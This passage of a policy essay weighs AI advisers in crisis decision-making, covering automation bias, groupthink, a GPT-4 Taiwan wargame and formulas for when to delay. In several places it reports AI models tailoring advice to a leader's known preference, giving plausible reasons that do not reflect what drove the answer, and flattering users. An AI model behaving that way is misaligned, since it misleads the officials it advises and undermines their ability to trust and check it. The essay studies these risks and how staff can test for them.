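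None of these tests involved advice in a crisis. The models Chen and colleagues tested are also now old, and current ones may mention hints more often, although papers from August and September 2026 still treat the problem as unsolved. A model may depend more on its written reasoning for a hard problem like a blockade. But a blockade also differs from an exam question, which usually has one right answer. Someone can make a respectable case for almost any response to a blockade, so a model can easily justify whichever option the prompt seems to favor.

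That could happen innocently. An aide types, "The president is leaning towards escorts. What do you recommend?" The AI adviser recommends escorts and gives four military reasons, without mentioning the president's preference. The president takes this as independent support. *Opening the Black Box* describes the same pattern in simpler settings, where models often go along with a user's mistaken premise and then produce a plausible case for it.

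Staff can test for this. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent with themselves, describes changing the factors that a model called decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the stated reasoning implies. In the Taiwan case, staff would tell the AI adviser that Japan has closed its ports and ask again. If it still recommends escorts, the ports weren't decisive, even if it first said they were. Staff could also delete the aide's sentence about the president and ask again. They can't do this with a human adviser, who can't forget what the president wants to hear. Each run takes minutes, and several can go on at once, but answers vary between runs, so staff should repeat each version a few times.

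Without such a test, asking for reasons may do harm. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) warn that the reasons a language model makes up tend to match what its users expect. They cite research showing that explanations that don't reflect how a model reached its answer can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. A leader who asks why and accepts a fluent reply can lose time and become more confident without learning whether the advice is sound.

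### How leaders judge human advisers

Human advisers don't fully know or disclose their reasons either. A general who recommends air strikes may sincerely cite the terrain and still be influenced by a career in the air force. Presidents can still use such advice because they know how the last operation went and which service stands to gain. They can also ask colleagues, and they can fire someone who misleads them.

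Unlike a human adviser, an AI cannot lose its career over bad advice. The company that built it and the agency that chose it can be held responsible, but neither is in the room to answer questions. Its track record may also soon become outdated, since a new version can replace it within months and may answer the same question differently. But staff can give an AI adviser thousands of test questions before a crisis and count its mistakes, which is more testing than any cabinet secretary would accept.

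American intelligence agencies have had to make analysts' judgments usable by people who can't inspect the analysts' minds. Their standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The National Intelligence University traces it to the September 2001 attacks and the intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, which led Congress to require reviews of analysts' methods in 2004. The first version followed in 2007, and the director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*.

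The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including their age and the possibility of deception. They must separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, and explain what would follow if an assumption were wrong. They also have to assess plausible alternatives and say whether their judgment has changed since the last report. For probability, they must use fixed terms:

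| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood, and analysts are not allowed to state both in the same sentence. An analyst might judge it very likely that Chinese ships will not fire first, but have low confidence in that judgment because it depends on a single intercept. A president who hears only "very likely" would not know how weak the evidence is.

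An AI adviser's paper could meet many of these requirements. The Iran memo that Alex de Waal obtained from Claude gave probabilities for most of its scenarios, although its estimate of 40–50 percent for a prolonged regional war spans two of the directive's terms, "unlikely" and "roughly even chance". Staff could tell the system to use the official terms, list its assumptions and name the evidence that would change its forecast. This would take seconds and give leaders specific points to challenge.

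The words "high confidence" are harder to rely on. They should reflect the quality of the evidence, but a language model can write them whether or not anyone has assessed that evidence. Agencies have also used confidence levels inconsistently because the directive never defined them, according to the National Intelligence University. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center, studies how to help analysts trust AI to the right degree. It reports that it remains unclear how analysts use an AI system's statements of uncertainty, or how far those statements affect their trust.

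The directive also covers only the intelligence agencies' analysis. It would apply to an AI-drafted assessment of Chinese intentions that an agency issued, but not to the Pentagon's options paper or a president's private exchange with a chatbot. Applying the same standards to options papers need not take long, since the directive already lets agencies adapt them to the time available.

### Accepting the answer without asking

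All this assumes that leaders ask about the AI's reasoning. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied people with very little time to do so. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received a recommendation attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

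Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This average seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with them, so they must have switched more often when it disagreed. Participants switched most often on a human analyst's advice when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, but more often on an algorithm's advice when the researchers described it as still in training.

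Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was correct and most people needed the help. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing. The task was also very different from a president's work. Horowitz and Kahn point out that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, which is partly why they considered the general public a fair sample.

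Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) came closer to testing how people use a chatbot. It reports three experiments on "cognitive surrender", its term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. The 1,372 participants, including a small additional online group, solved seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short, confident explanation.

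| Condition | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Second, no time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| Second, 30-second limit | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

In the second experiment, the figures for people with AI cover only those who used the chatbot at least twice.

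People in the first experiment who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8 percent of the time. That number exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The drop in correct answers from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure, and it is still large. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

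The time limit made people less accurate but did not clearly make them more willing to follow wrong advice. Those who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it about 75 percent of the time without a limit and 72 percent with one. If leaders behave the same way, extra time alone will not make them question an AI adviser.

Paying people for correct answers and telling them after each problem whether they had been right raised the share who rejected the chatbot's wrong answers from 20 to 42 percent. Shaw and Nave combined the two measures, so it is unclear how much each contributed. National leaders have far stronger incentives than the 20 cents and lottery entry offered for each correct answer, but they rarely find out within minutes whether the advice they received was good.

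Shaw and Nave's participants solved short puzzles alone with GPT-4o, which is now dated. The British officials in the exercise run by Hughes and colleagues were far more careful, but they could talk to one another and knew that researchers were watching. A president alone with a chatbot is probably closer to Shaw and Nave's participants, though no published experiment has compared the two settings with senior leaders.

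Leaders can also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes how the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgment instead. Simply telling leaders to be more suspicious of AI would make this kind of mistake more likely.

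### What training can do

Training should bring a user's trust closer to the system's reliability, but a short introduction to AI may not be enough. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched to an algorithm's answer 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. A minister who has had only one briefing on AI could be in the group that switches most often. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI also made better use of the algorithm's advice, raising their accuracy from around 50 to nearly 70 percent.

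But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's backgrounds and did not train anyone, so some other difference between the groups may explain the pattern. The same problem affects the finding that cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, are less prone to automation bias than the public. That study compared 236 cadets, who did the aircraft task in May 2025, with 702 similar members of the public from the earlier experiment. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but fewer than half of those invited volunteered for the study. The cadets are also decades away from the jobs in which they might advise a president.

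Shaw and Nave's third experiment is better evidence on feedback because they assigned people to conditions at random. It suggests that staff could run an afternoon's exercise with the real AI adviser, plant several errors in its papers, and afterwards show participants which ones they missed. Most of the advice should be sound, so that participants also learn what they lose by rejecting it. Nobody seems to have published a test of such an exercise with cabinet-level officials.

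Experience with an accurate AI can teach officials to trust it too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An official whose chatbot has been right all year has had little practice catching its errors. As models improve, officials may get regular practice only from errors planted on purpose.

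Probasco and colleagues propose a fuller program for military commands. Operators would study the system and try it out in safe conditions, and those involved in lethal decisions could take exams. Units would recertify often, and the military would keep a central record of AI failures. The staff who prepare presidents' papers could also take exams, though presidents themselves will not. Directive 203 already requires analysts to train in its standards every year, but it does not require this of the officials who read their work. Hughes and colleagues found that technical knowledge varied greatly among those officials and their staff, so they recommend basic briefings on AI for both groups.

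### A record from ordinary days

Even a well-trained leader needs a track record to judge how far to trust an AI adviser, and most of that record will come from routine work. Some of the record should still apply in a crisis. For example, a system that has accurately translated thousands of Chinese naval messages will probably do the same with the next one, unless the Chinese navy has changed its codewords or is trying to deceive.

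The record is much less useful for forecasts. Probasco and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to fail when conditions differ from those in their training data, as models of shopping and traffic did when the pandemic began in 2020. Weather forecasters have enormous amounts of data and well-understood physical laws, and still can't predict reliably much beyond a week. Wars and uprisings are rare, so they provide less data, and adversaries hide what matters most. Even unlimited data would leave some uncertainty, because the other side may not yet have decided what to do.

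Small numbers make this worse. Suppose an AI adviser has correctly forecast the outcome of ten crises in a row. A system that was wrong 26 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing that, since

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even if an adviser is right in ten crises out of ten, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about one in four. Bringing that upper limit down to 1 percent would take about 300 correct forecasts in a row on comparable questions, and for a crisis such as a blockade of Taiwan, there aren't even ten past cases to test it on.

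A staff can partly test an AI adviser's judgment by scoring its forecasts on smaller questions that resolve quickly, such as whether Chinese coastguard ships will enter a certain zone this week. After a few hundred forecasts, the staff could check whether events the adviser called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. That would be a better guide to its judgment than a year of it summarizing meetings well. But many of the forecasts would concern the same few ships and commanders, and nearly all would come from weeks when Beijing had no intention of starting a crisis.

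## What does it cost to treat the AI as one more voice at the table?

However good an AI adviser's record is, its advice still has to compete with that of the people in the room, as it did in the Carnegie workshop. Weighing the two takes meeting time, which some scholars of presidential decisions would consider well spent. People may also stop arguing once they have the AI's answer, which would shorten the meeting but lead to a worse decision.

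### What another adviser adds to a meeting

Deputies choosing among three courses of action have three pairs to compare. If an AI adviser raises the number of options to eight, they have 28 pairs. Officials discard weak options first, so they don't compare every pair, but they still have to read each weak option and agree on why it is weak. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with a "firehose of information" in a crisis.

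Settling disagreements takes longer than reading. An experiment in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much longer. Sixty people answered 42 medical questions alone. Ten groups of three then discussed the questions before giving final answers, while the other participants reconsidered theirs alone. The median time was 51 minutes for the discussions and 11 for reconsidering alone, a difference of about a minute per question. These groups had no AI and didn't have to agree. A committee that had to agree on a recommendation about a blockade would take far longer on that single question.

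If the meeting has to end on time, time spent on an AI adviser leaves less for the human advisers. Nine deputies who share half an hour have 3 minutes and 20 seconds each. If they spend ten minutes on the AI adviser's list, each has about 2 minutes and 13 seconds. The decision is not delayed, but someone may not have time to explain, for example, why the Japanese government will refuse a proposal.

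Officials also have to decide how much the AI's view should count. A deputy secretary of the Treasury speaks for the people who would carry out the sanctions, so an objection from the Treasury may mean the sanctions would go badly. An AI adviser doesn't represent a department. It also has no vote in the Principals Committee, so members can dismiss its advice in seconds. But if one of them adopts that advice, the others have to argue with a colleague who does have a vote.

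### The case for more argument

The Yale psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term groupthink in 1972. He argued that members of a close group under stress censor themselves, take silence for agreement and press doubters to conform. One of his main examples was the Bay of Pigs in 1961, when President Kennedy's advisers kept their doubts to themselves and approved a landing in Cuba by about 1,400 exiles, which failed within three days. Janis advised leaders to hold back their own preference at first, appoint a devil's advocate and call a second meeting for remaining doubts, and most of these steps take time.

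Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, proposed "multiple advocacy" in the same year. He thought presidents would decide better if advisers argued for rival options in front of them, but he did not think adding voices was enough. He also thought that no adviser should have far more information, analytical help or influence than the others, that the president had to help keep the debate fair, and that there must be enough time for give and take. George wanted a neutral custodian, normally the national security adviser, to find someone to argue for an option that lacked a supporter.

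An AI adviser could make a case for almost any option within minutes. Chivvis and Kavanagh think it could also keep leaders from fixing on the first option they hear or on the latest news. They expect considering the extra options to take time, but think the delay may be worth it if the decision improves.

It is less clear whether a machine makes a good devil's advocate. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* that people assigned to the role often don't believe what they are arguing and risk becoming outcasts if they challenge someone powerful. An AI doesn't face that risk, but everyone in the room knows it would argue the other side just as readily.

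### Two Deputies Committees, one crisis

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones 2024) describes a wargame at George Mason University in December 2023 that allows a direct comparison of what people and an AI would recommend. Nine people, many of them former officials, played a Deputies Committee. OpenAI's GPT-4, with no special training, played a second committee, answering for each of the nine deputies and for the group. A team provided by the university's National Security Institute played China and responded to each committee separately. The organizers assumed that the president approved whatever either committee recommended.

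In the scenario, set in 2026, the American destroyer USS *Barry* breaks down near the Taiwan Strait. Chinese coastguard vessels surround it, and one fires on a helicopter that comes to help. The game had three turns, each lasting about 40 minutes, including 30 minutes for discussion.

| Turn | New events | Human committee | GPT-4 committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese vessels surround the *Barry* | Reach the ship, with lethal force if necessary; warn that economic and military options are open | Use force only in defense; seek high-level talks; plan for evacuation and humanitarian aid |
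| 2 | China threatens trade routes, attacks Taiwan's networks and jams communications | Prepare to escort merchant ships; disrupt the jamming with a deniable cyber operation | Strengthen Taiwan's cyber defenses; sanction some Chinese commanders; plan public messages |
| 3 | A laser disables an American satellite; Chinese troops gather near Kinmen and Matsu, small islands that Taiwan holds | Impose massive sanctions; escort ships; defend Taiwan's main island but not the small ones | Prepare a rapid military response; condemn China; soften the effects of a Chinese export ban; manage space debris |
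| Outcome | | China backs down | China invades Kinmen and Matsu and prepares to invade Taiwan |

GPT-4's lists touched on nearly everything a policymaker might consider. They were only somewhat longer than the human ones (Jaffer and Jones print 27 measures for GPT-4 and 21 for the people), but they covered more subjects and settled fewer questions. The last list had 11 entries and dealt with space debris, diplomacy and public communication twice each. At three minutes per entry, a committee would need 33 minutes to discuss it, more than the human deputies had for their whole discussion.

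Some of those minutes might have been well spent. The human committee never considered evacuation and humanitarian plans, a broad communications strategy or a campaign against Chinese propaganda. In the debriefs, the players said they would probably have considered such options, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI had suggested them, though that is easy to say after a game. An aide with a chatbot could have found these options before the meeting and brought them in on a single page, so the result supports using AI but doesn't show that it needs a seat at the table.

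The people also contributed things that GPT-4 did not. Their plan for escorts drew on their memory of the 1980s "Tanker War", when the US Navy protected shipping in the Gulf. They judged that nobody could defend Kinmen and Matsu. As the crisis grew, they moved on to larger aims, while GPT-4 still put the safety of American personnel first even after the *Barry* was under way again.

GPT-4 left many questions unanswered. In the first turn, it ranked the goals of only four of its nine deputies and gave none of the individual recommendations the organizers had requested. In the second, it gave no rankings or recommendations for any deputy. The organizers chose not to repeat the questions, for realism, and in the third turn they forgot to ask for the individual answers. A limit on reply length may have caused GPT-4's omissions, and a current model should have little trouble with nine short questionnaires.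 Real officials would surely have asked again, which would have taken a few minutes.

The opposite endings are the most striking result and the hardest to learn from. The China players said they had judged the human committee more willing to fight than GPT-4's. But the human committee had decided not to defend the small islands, while GPT-4's had recommended preparing for a rapid response there. That signal came too late to change the players' view of GPT-4's committee.

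This was one game without a proper control, and Americans played China, so they may have reacted as Americans would. The organizers also had not fully separated the China players from the human deputies' discussions, where they could have heard for themselves how determined the deputies were. Another team might have fired on the escorts. GPT-4's caution may have come from its safety training or from the wording of the prompts, and the model is now far out of date.

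Neither committee mixed people and AI, which is the main limitation in judging the drawbacks of adding an AI voice. Jaffer and Jones suggest a later game with two human committees, only one of which has an AI assistant. Timing both would show whether the assistant lengthened the discussion.

### When the group goes along

A committee can also decide faster because its members argue less. One expert at the Carnegie workshop compared the AI to Henry Kissinger, whom few junior officials would have interrupted. Chivvis and Kavanagh fear that a group that trusts the AI too much, especially when short of time, would converge on the AI's view and sideline even its most experienced members. A 40-minute debate might then take ten minutes. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that leaving the final decision to a person may not help if the AI is "effectively running the show".

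Keren Yarhi-Milo, the dean of Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA), studies how leaders decide to use force. She is more concerned about an AI that agrees with the leader. Her TIME essay, *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), describes a real risk that AI will amplify leaders' biases and hand back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". She also writes, in a passage quoted in Columbia SIPA's *Keren Yarhi-Milo*, that one person ultimately bears the weight of the decision, and that the tools "should never let a president forget it".

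A mathematical model helps explain how this could happen even if the AI is well informed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) assume an AI that aims both to be accurate and to leave the person it advises feeling well served, which gives it an incentive to tilt its advice towards what that person would like to believe. People who don't expect the tilt mistake the AI's agreement for information. People who expect it can correct for part of it, but Egorov and Sonin find that they still learn less, because the advice depends less on the facts.

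Invented numbers show how much this could matter to a president who favors naval escorts and gives them an even chance of working. An impartial adviser endorses escorts 90 percent of the time if they would work and 10 percent of the time if they would not. Its endorsement should raise the president's estimate from 50 to 90 percent. A flattering adviser endorses them 95 percent of the time if they would work and 60 percent of the time if they would not. After its endorsement, the chance that escorts would work is

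0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

A president who knows that the AI adviser flatters learns little from its agreement, but one who thinks it is impartial will believe the 90 percent figure. A deputy with doubts then has to argue against both the president and what looks like independent analysis.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders are far too confident to follow a machine against their own judgment. That is plausible, especially for a nuclear launch, the essay's subject. But it doesn't answer Yarhi-Milo's point, because leaders don't need humility to accept advice that matches their own views, and the most self-assured president may enjoy such advice the most.

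People can also like an AI's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed with ChatGPT or another person how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed what they did with the money. But a donation depends mostly on a person's values, and a president may be easier to sway on a prediction, such as whether China will fire first.

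### What AI does to group decisions

The most encouraging recent experiment used an AI that could not recommend anything. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three people chose among three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and the group could be sure of the best candidate only by pooling it. A Deputies Committee faces a similar problem when the CIA, the Treasury and the Pentagon each know something the others don't.

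The AI, based on GPT-5, followed the chat without knowing how the candidates compared. It summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without the AI, and in 26 of 46 both when it wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately. Participants rated the shared version higher, and some who received private messages disliked that the AI was telling each member something different.

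Groups with and without the AI exchanged similar numbers of messages and replied about equally quickly. This is good evidence that an AI can improve a discussion without lengthening it much, at least when it manages the argument instead of taking a side. But the participants were strangers typing to one another about a question with a correct answer. Deputies know each other well, some hold grudges, and they have to respond to crises such as a blockade without a known correct answer.

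AI that does offer answers has more mixed effects. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied expert trivia players in teams with two AI teammates. The people agreed on an answer, saw what each AI suggested, and then made a final choice. They missed a correct suggestion in 3.9 percent of cases and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7 percent, so too much trust was the less common mistake. But when one AI agreed with their wrong answer, they failed to adopt the other's correct suggestion 64.5 percent of the time, and the strongest teams were particularly prone to this. This fits Yarhi-Milo's concern, though here the AI agreed by mistake and not to please anyone.

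Rank makes dissent harder. Lee and colleagues tested two ways for an AI to support the "junior" member in 24 groups that each also had three "seniors". When the AI raised its own counterarguments after every eight messages, the atmosphere improved and members were more satisfied. In the other arrangement, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. An AI that raises some doubts first may help a nervous analyst in a room of cabinet secretaries more than one that delivers the analyst's own.

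Counterarguments can become a burden if they never stop. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant was relieved that "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion", but the paper also hypothesizes that too much challenge overloads a group and leads to worse decisions. A livelier debate also doesn't necessarily change the result. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues had students discuss a dilemma about self-driving cars, some of them with a supportive or contrarian AI teammate. The AI changed the students' arguments more than their choices. A committee could likewise spend half an hour on an AI's objections and still recommend escorts, perhaps with better reasons.

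### One AI for each department

The White House has told security agencies to buy advanced models from several suppliers, so the State Department and the Pentagon may well bring different AI advisers to the same crisis. Those advisers could lean in different directions before they receive any reports. In a test described in CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, some models, including Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2, leaned towards escalation, while Claude, GPT and Mistral leaned towards de-escalation. Those versions are old, but *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) also found systematic differences between Claude, GPT and Gemini in simulated nuclear crises. A purchasing office's choice of model could therefore make its department's advice more hawkish without anyone intending it.

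The department that owns a system writes its instructions and chooses the documents it uses. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded agencies to have the most capable systems, which would give the Pentagon more influence in a crisis. That would violate George's condition that no adviser should have far greater resources than the others. The Pentagon might arrive with six detailed military options while the State Department was still drafting its approach to Beijing, and deputies tend to discuss the options they have been given.

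Agreement between departments' AI advisers can mislead as well. If three advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, then a unanimous answer to a yes-or-no question is right

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93 percent

of the time. If all three are copies of the same commercial model reading the same reports, their unanimous answer is still right only 70 percent of the time. The principals would hear three departments agree in both cases.

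In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use several AI advisers. Working individually, 348 participants made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AIs that were each 70 percent accurate. Three advisers helped more than one, but five helped no more than three. Participants relied too heavily on advisers that strongly agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people were less willing to adopt a partner's wording if they thought the partner was an AI, though this reluctance weakened in groups where AI agents made up a large share. A principal might therefore defer to five AI advisers even if they would question one.

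There seems to be no public rule on who settles a contradiction between two departments' AI advisers. The national security adviser, whom George describes as a neutral custodian, is the natural choice. But Marco Rubio holds that post and is also secretary of state, so he would be judging between his own department's system and the Pentagon's. A third AI could settle the contradiction, but some office would have to run it, and that office might not be neutral either.

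Staff could at least find out why the two systems disagree. They would give each one the other's documents and assumptions and run both again, which takes minutes. If the answers now match, the dispute was about facts, which people can check. If the Pentagon's AI still recommends strikes and the State Department's still recommends talks, the systems differ in judgment, and the president has to choose between them, as when two cabinet secretaries disagree. The exchange may fail, though, if an agency refuses to let another department's system read its secret sources.

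### Ways to keep the cost down

Keeping the AI out of the meeting is the simplest way to save meeting time. Jensen and Macias's proposal at CSIS, a language model adapted to past NSC records, would keep it out. They wanted the outgoing Biden team and the incoming Trump team to preserve those records together. On Ukraine, for instance, the new staff could have used the model to quickly review why Biden's officials feared escalation, then developed their own options. They also proposed shared "playbooks", in which the model would draw on each department's data to build a common picture and a menu of options. Staff could test a policy against AI-generated scenarios.

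A shared system would spare deputies some disputes caused by rival systems. It would also remove some of the competition that George wanted, because every department would start from the same list of options. A model adapted to past conclusions may favor whatever officials agreed on last time, which would do little to prevent groupthink. The proposal is a short essay that reports no trial, and it was written before the NSC lost many of the experts who might notice what the list leaves out.

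The deputies could also use the AI only to challenge the option they already prefer. They would reach a provisional choice, give the AI ten minutes of the meeting, and ask for its three strongest objections and one alternative. Córdova and colleagues' results give this some support, since their AI also intervened when agreement came early. The time limit matters because a language model can keep producing objections for as long as people keep answering them. Over many meetings, the challenge could become a formality.

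Leaders could also consult the AI only on request. This adds no delay when nobody asks, but a group that is sure of itself, the kind Janis worried about, has little reason to ask. A president who does ask may mention the option they favor, and the AI may simply agree, as Yarhi-Milo fears.

The table estimates the meeting time at stake in the earlier invented example of a 24-hour decision. Its figures are guesses and assume that the deputies, the principals and the full NSC each meet once.

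| Use of the AI | Extra meeting time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser in all three meetings | 60 minutes, at 20 per meeting | Members may defer to it |
| Staff work only | None | Leaders may not know what it contributed |
| One challenge to the deputies' preferred option | 10 minutes | May become a ritual |
| On request | 0–10 minutes | Confident groups won't ask |

Faster drafting saved eight hours in that example, so even the full hour would use up only an eighth of that. Meeting time alone is unlikely to make a day-long decision slower than it would be without AI. Meeting time is a much bigger problem if the principals can meet for only half an hour.

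The order in which people hear the advice may matter as much as the time it takes. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes studies in which information from a chatbot helped groups most when it came early in the discussion. But an early recommendation could anchor everyone who hears it. A chair could have the AI supply facts and questions at the start, ask each deputy to write down a preferred option, and only then show the group the AI's recommendation. The human players at George Mason spent about ten minutes of each turn on similar surveys, but writing down one preference would take perhaps two.

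## When is a slower decision the better one?

Ten minutes of objections or two hours of checking is worthwhile only if it prevents mistakes that would do more harm than the delay. The harm can be enormous either way. A government may lose ground it can't recover while it waits, or it may hurry and use force over a false report, as American commanders nearly did with the Chinese ship.

The Korean War illustrates what can be lost by waiting. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950 and took Seoul on 28 June, two days before President Truman committed American ground troops. A faster decision would probably not have saved the city, since the first American battalion did not meet the North Koreans until 5 July, five days after the order. But each day of discussion in Washington gave the invaders another day to push south before American troops could slow them.

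### Cuba, October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case of a decision that changed because leaders had time. President Kennedy learned on the morning of 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he and his advisers spent most of that day discussing how large an air strike to order.

| Date | What happened in Washington |
|---|---|
| 16 October | Kennedy sees the evidence and leans towards bombing the missile sites |
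| 18 October | Support among his advisers moves towards a naval blockade |
| 19 October | The advisers split into groups, write up rival plans and criticize each other's |
| 20 October | Kennedy settles on a blockade |
| 21 October | An air force general tells him that a strike could not be sure of destroying every missile |
| 22 October | Kennedy announces the blockade |

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, raised the idea of a blockade on the first evening of the Cuban missile crisis. An AI adviser could have listed it within minutes, but Kennedy's advisers would still have needed to hear the objections to an air strike, including Robert Kennedy's comparison with Pearl Harbor. *AI Arms and Influence* puts the recorded meetings of Kennedy's committee at 43 hours and about 260,000 words.

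AI Frontiers argues that leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, and many of the most dangerous proposals of the Cuban missile crisis came in its first days. In a television interview that December, Kennedy said he probably would not have chosen as prudently if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours.

The extra days of discussion helped by moving Kennedy to an option that was less likely to end in disaster if his information was wrong. They did not correct the most dangerous factual errors. American intelligence badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, and Kennedy did not know that those troops had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. An air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers in the first hour, though nobody can be sure that it would have led to nuclear war.

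Waiting was also less risky than usual that week, because Moscow did not know that the Americans had found the missiles and Kennedy could deliberate in secret. The delay still made an air strike riskier, since by 20 October intelligence officials believed that some of the missiles could already be fired. A president facing a blockade of Taiwan would have less privacy, because anyone can buy satellite pictures of the ships.

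### Six minutes in November 1979

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon and at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch. Missile crews went on higher alert and fighter aircraft took off. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without him aboard.

Officers then contacted the satellite and radar stations that would have detected real missiles, and none had detected any. Within about six minutes, the officers concluded that the alarm was false. A training program that simulated a Soviet attack had got into the live warning system.

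The check took six minutes, which is a long time when a president may have less than ten to decide. It was even that quick only because the officers could reach the raw sensor data without going through the faulty computer. If an AI system merged all the radar and satellite reports into one assessment and officers saw only that, they might have nothing independent to compare it with. A government that wants faster warning therefore has a good reason to keep the separate feeds as well, even if officers rarely look at them.

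*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts how a Soviet warning system showed an American attack in 1983, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of passing on the alarm. He relied on his own judgment, and he was right. The article warns that automation bias could make a future officer in his position less likely to suspect an error.

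### A rule for when to wait

A simple rule can combine the two costs. Let p₀ be the chance of a mistake if the leader acts now and p₁ the chance after more checking. Let C be the cost of a mistake, d the cost of each hour of delay and t the number of hours. The leader should wait if

(p₀ − p₁) × C > d × t

The left side is the harm that checking can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the price of the delay.

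Suppose checking would cut the chance of a mistake from 10 to 3 percent, a mistake would cause 100 units of harm, and each hour of delay would cause 2. Checking would then prevent 7 units of harm on average (0.07 × 100), so the leader should wait for the check if it takes less than three and a half hours. A three-hour check would cause 6 units of harm through delay, while a four-hour check would cause 8, which is more than it prevents.

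That calculation assumes the check brings no benefit until it is finished, as when waiting for one engineer to identify a ship's cargo. But many checks bring most of their benefit early. In the table, the same fall from 10 to 3 percent comes in steps.

| Hours of checking | Chance of a mistake | Expected cost of a mistake | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 6% | 6 | 2 | 8 |
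| 2 | 4% | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 3% | 3 | 8 | 11 |

Three hours of checking is better than none but worse than one or two, because the third hour prevents 1 unit of expected harm and adds 2. A leader who can stop at any point should therefore continue only if the next hour is likely to prevent more harm than it adds, however useful the checking has been so far.

If software could complete all these checks in one hour, the total would fall to 5. Faster drafting helps by letting the checks start sooner. But using the saved hours for discussion would still add 2 units per hour if the president could have acted earlier.

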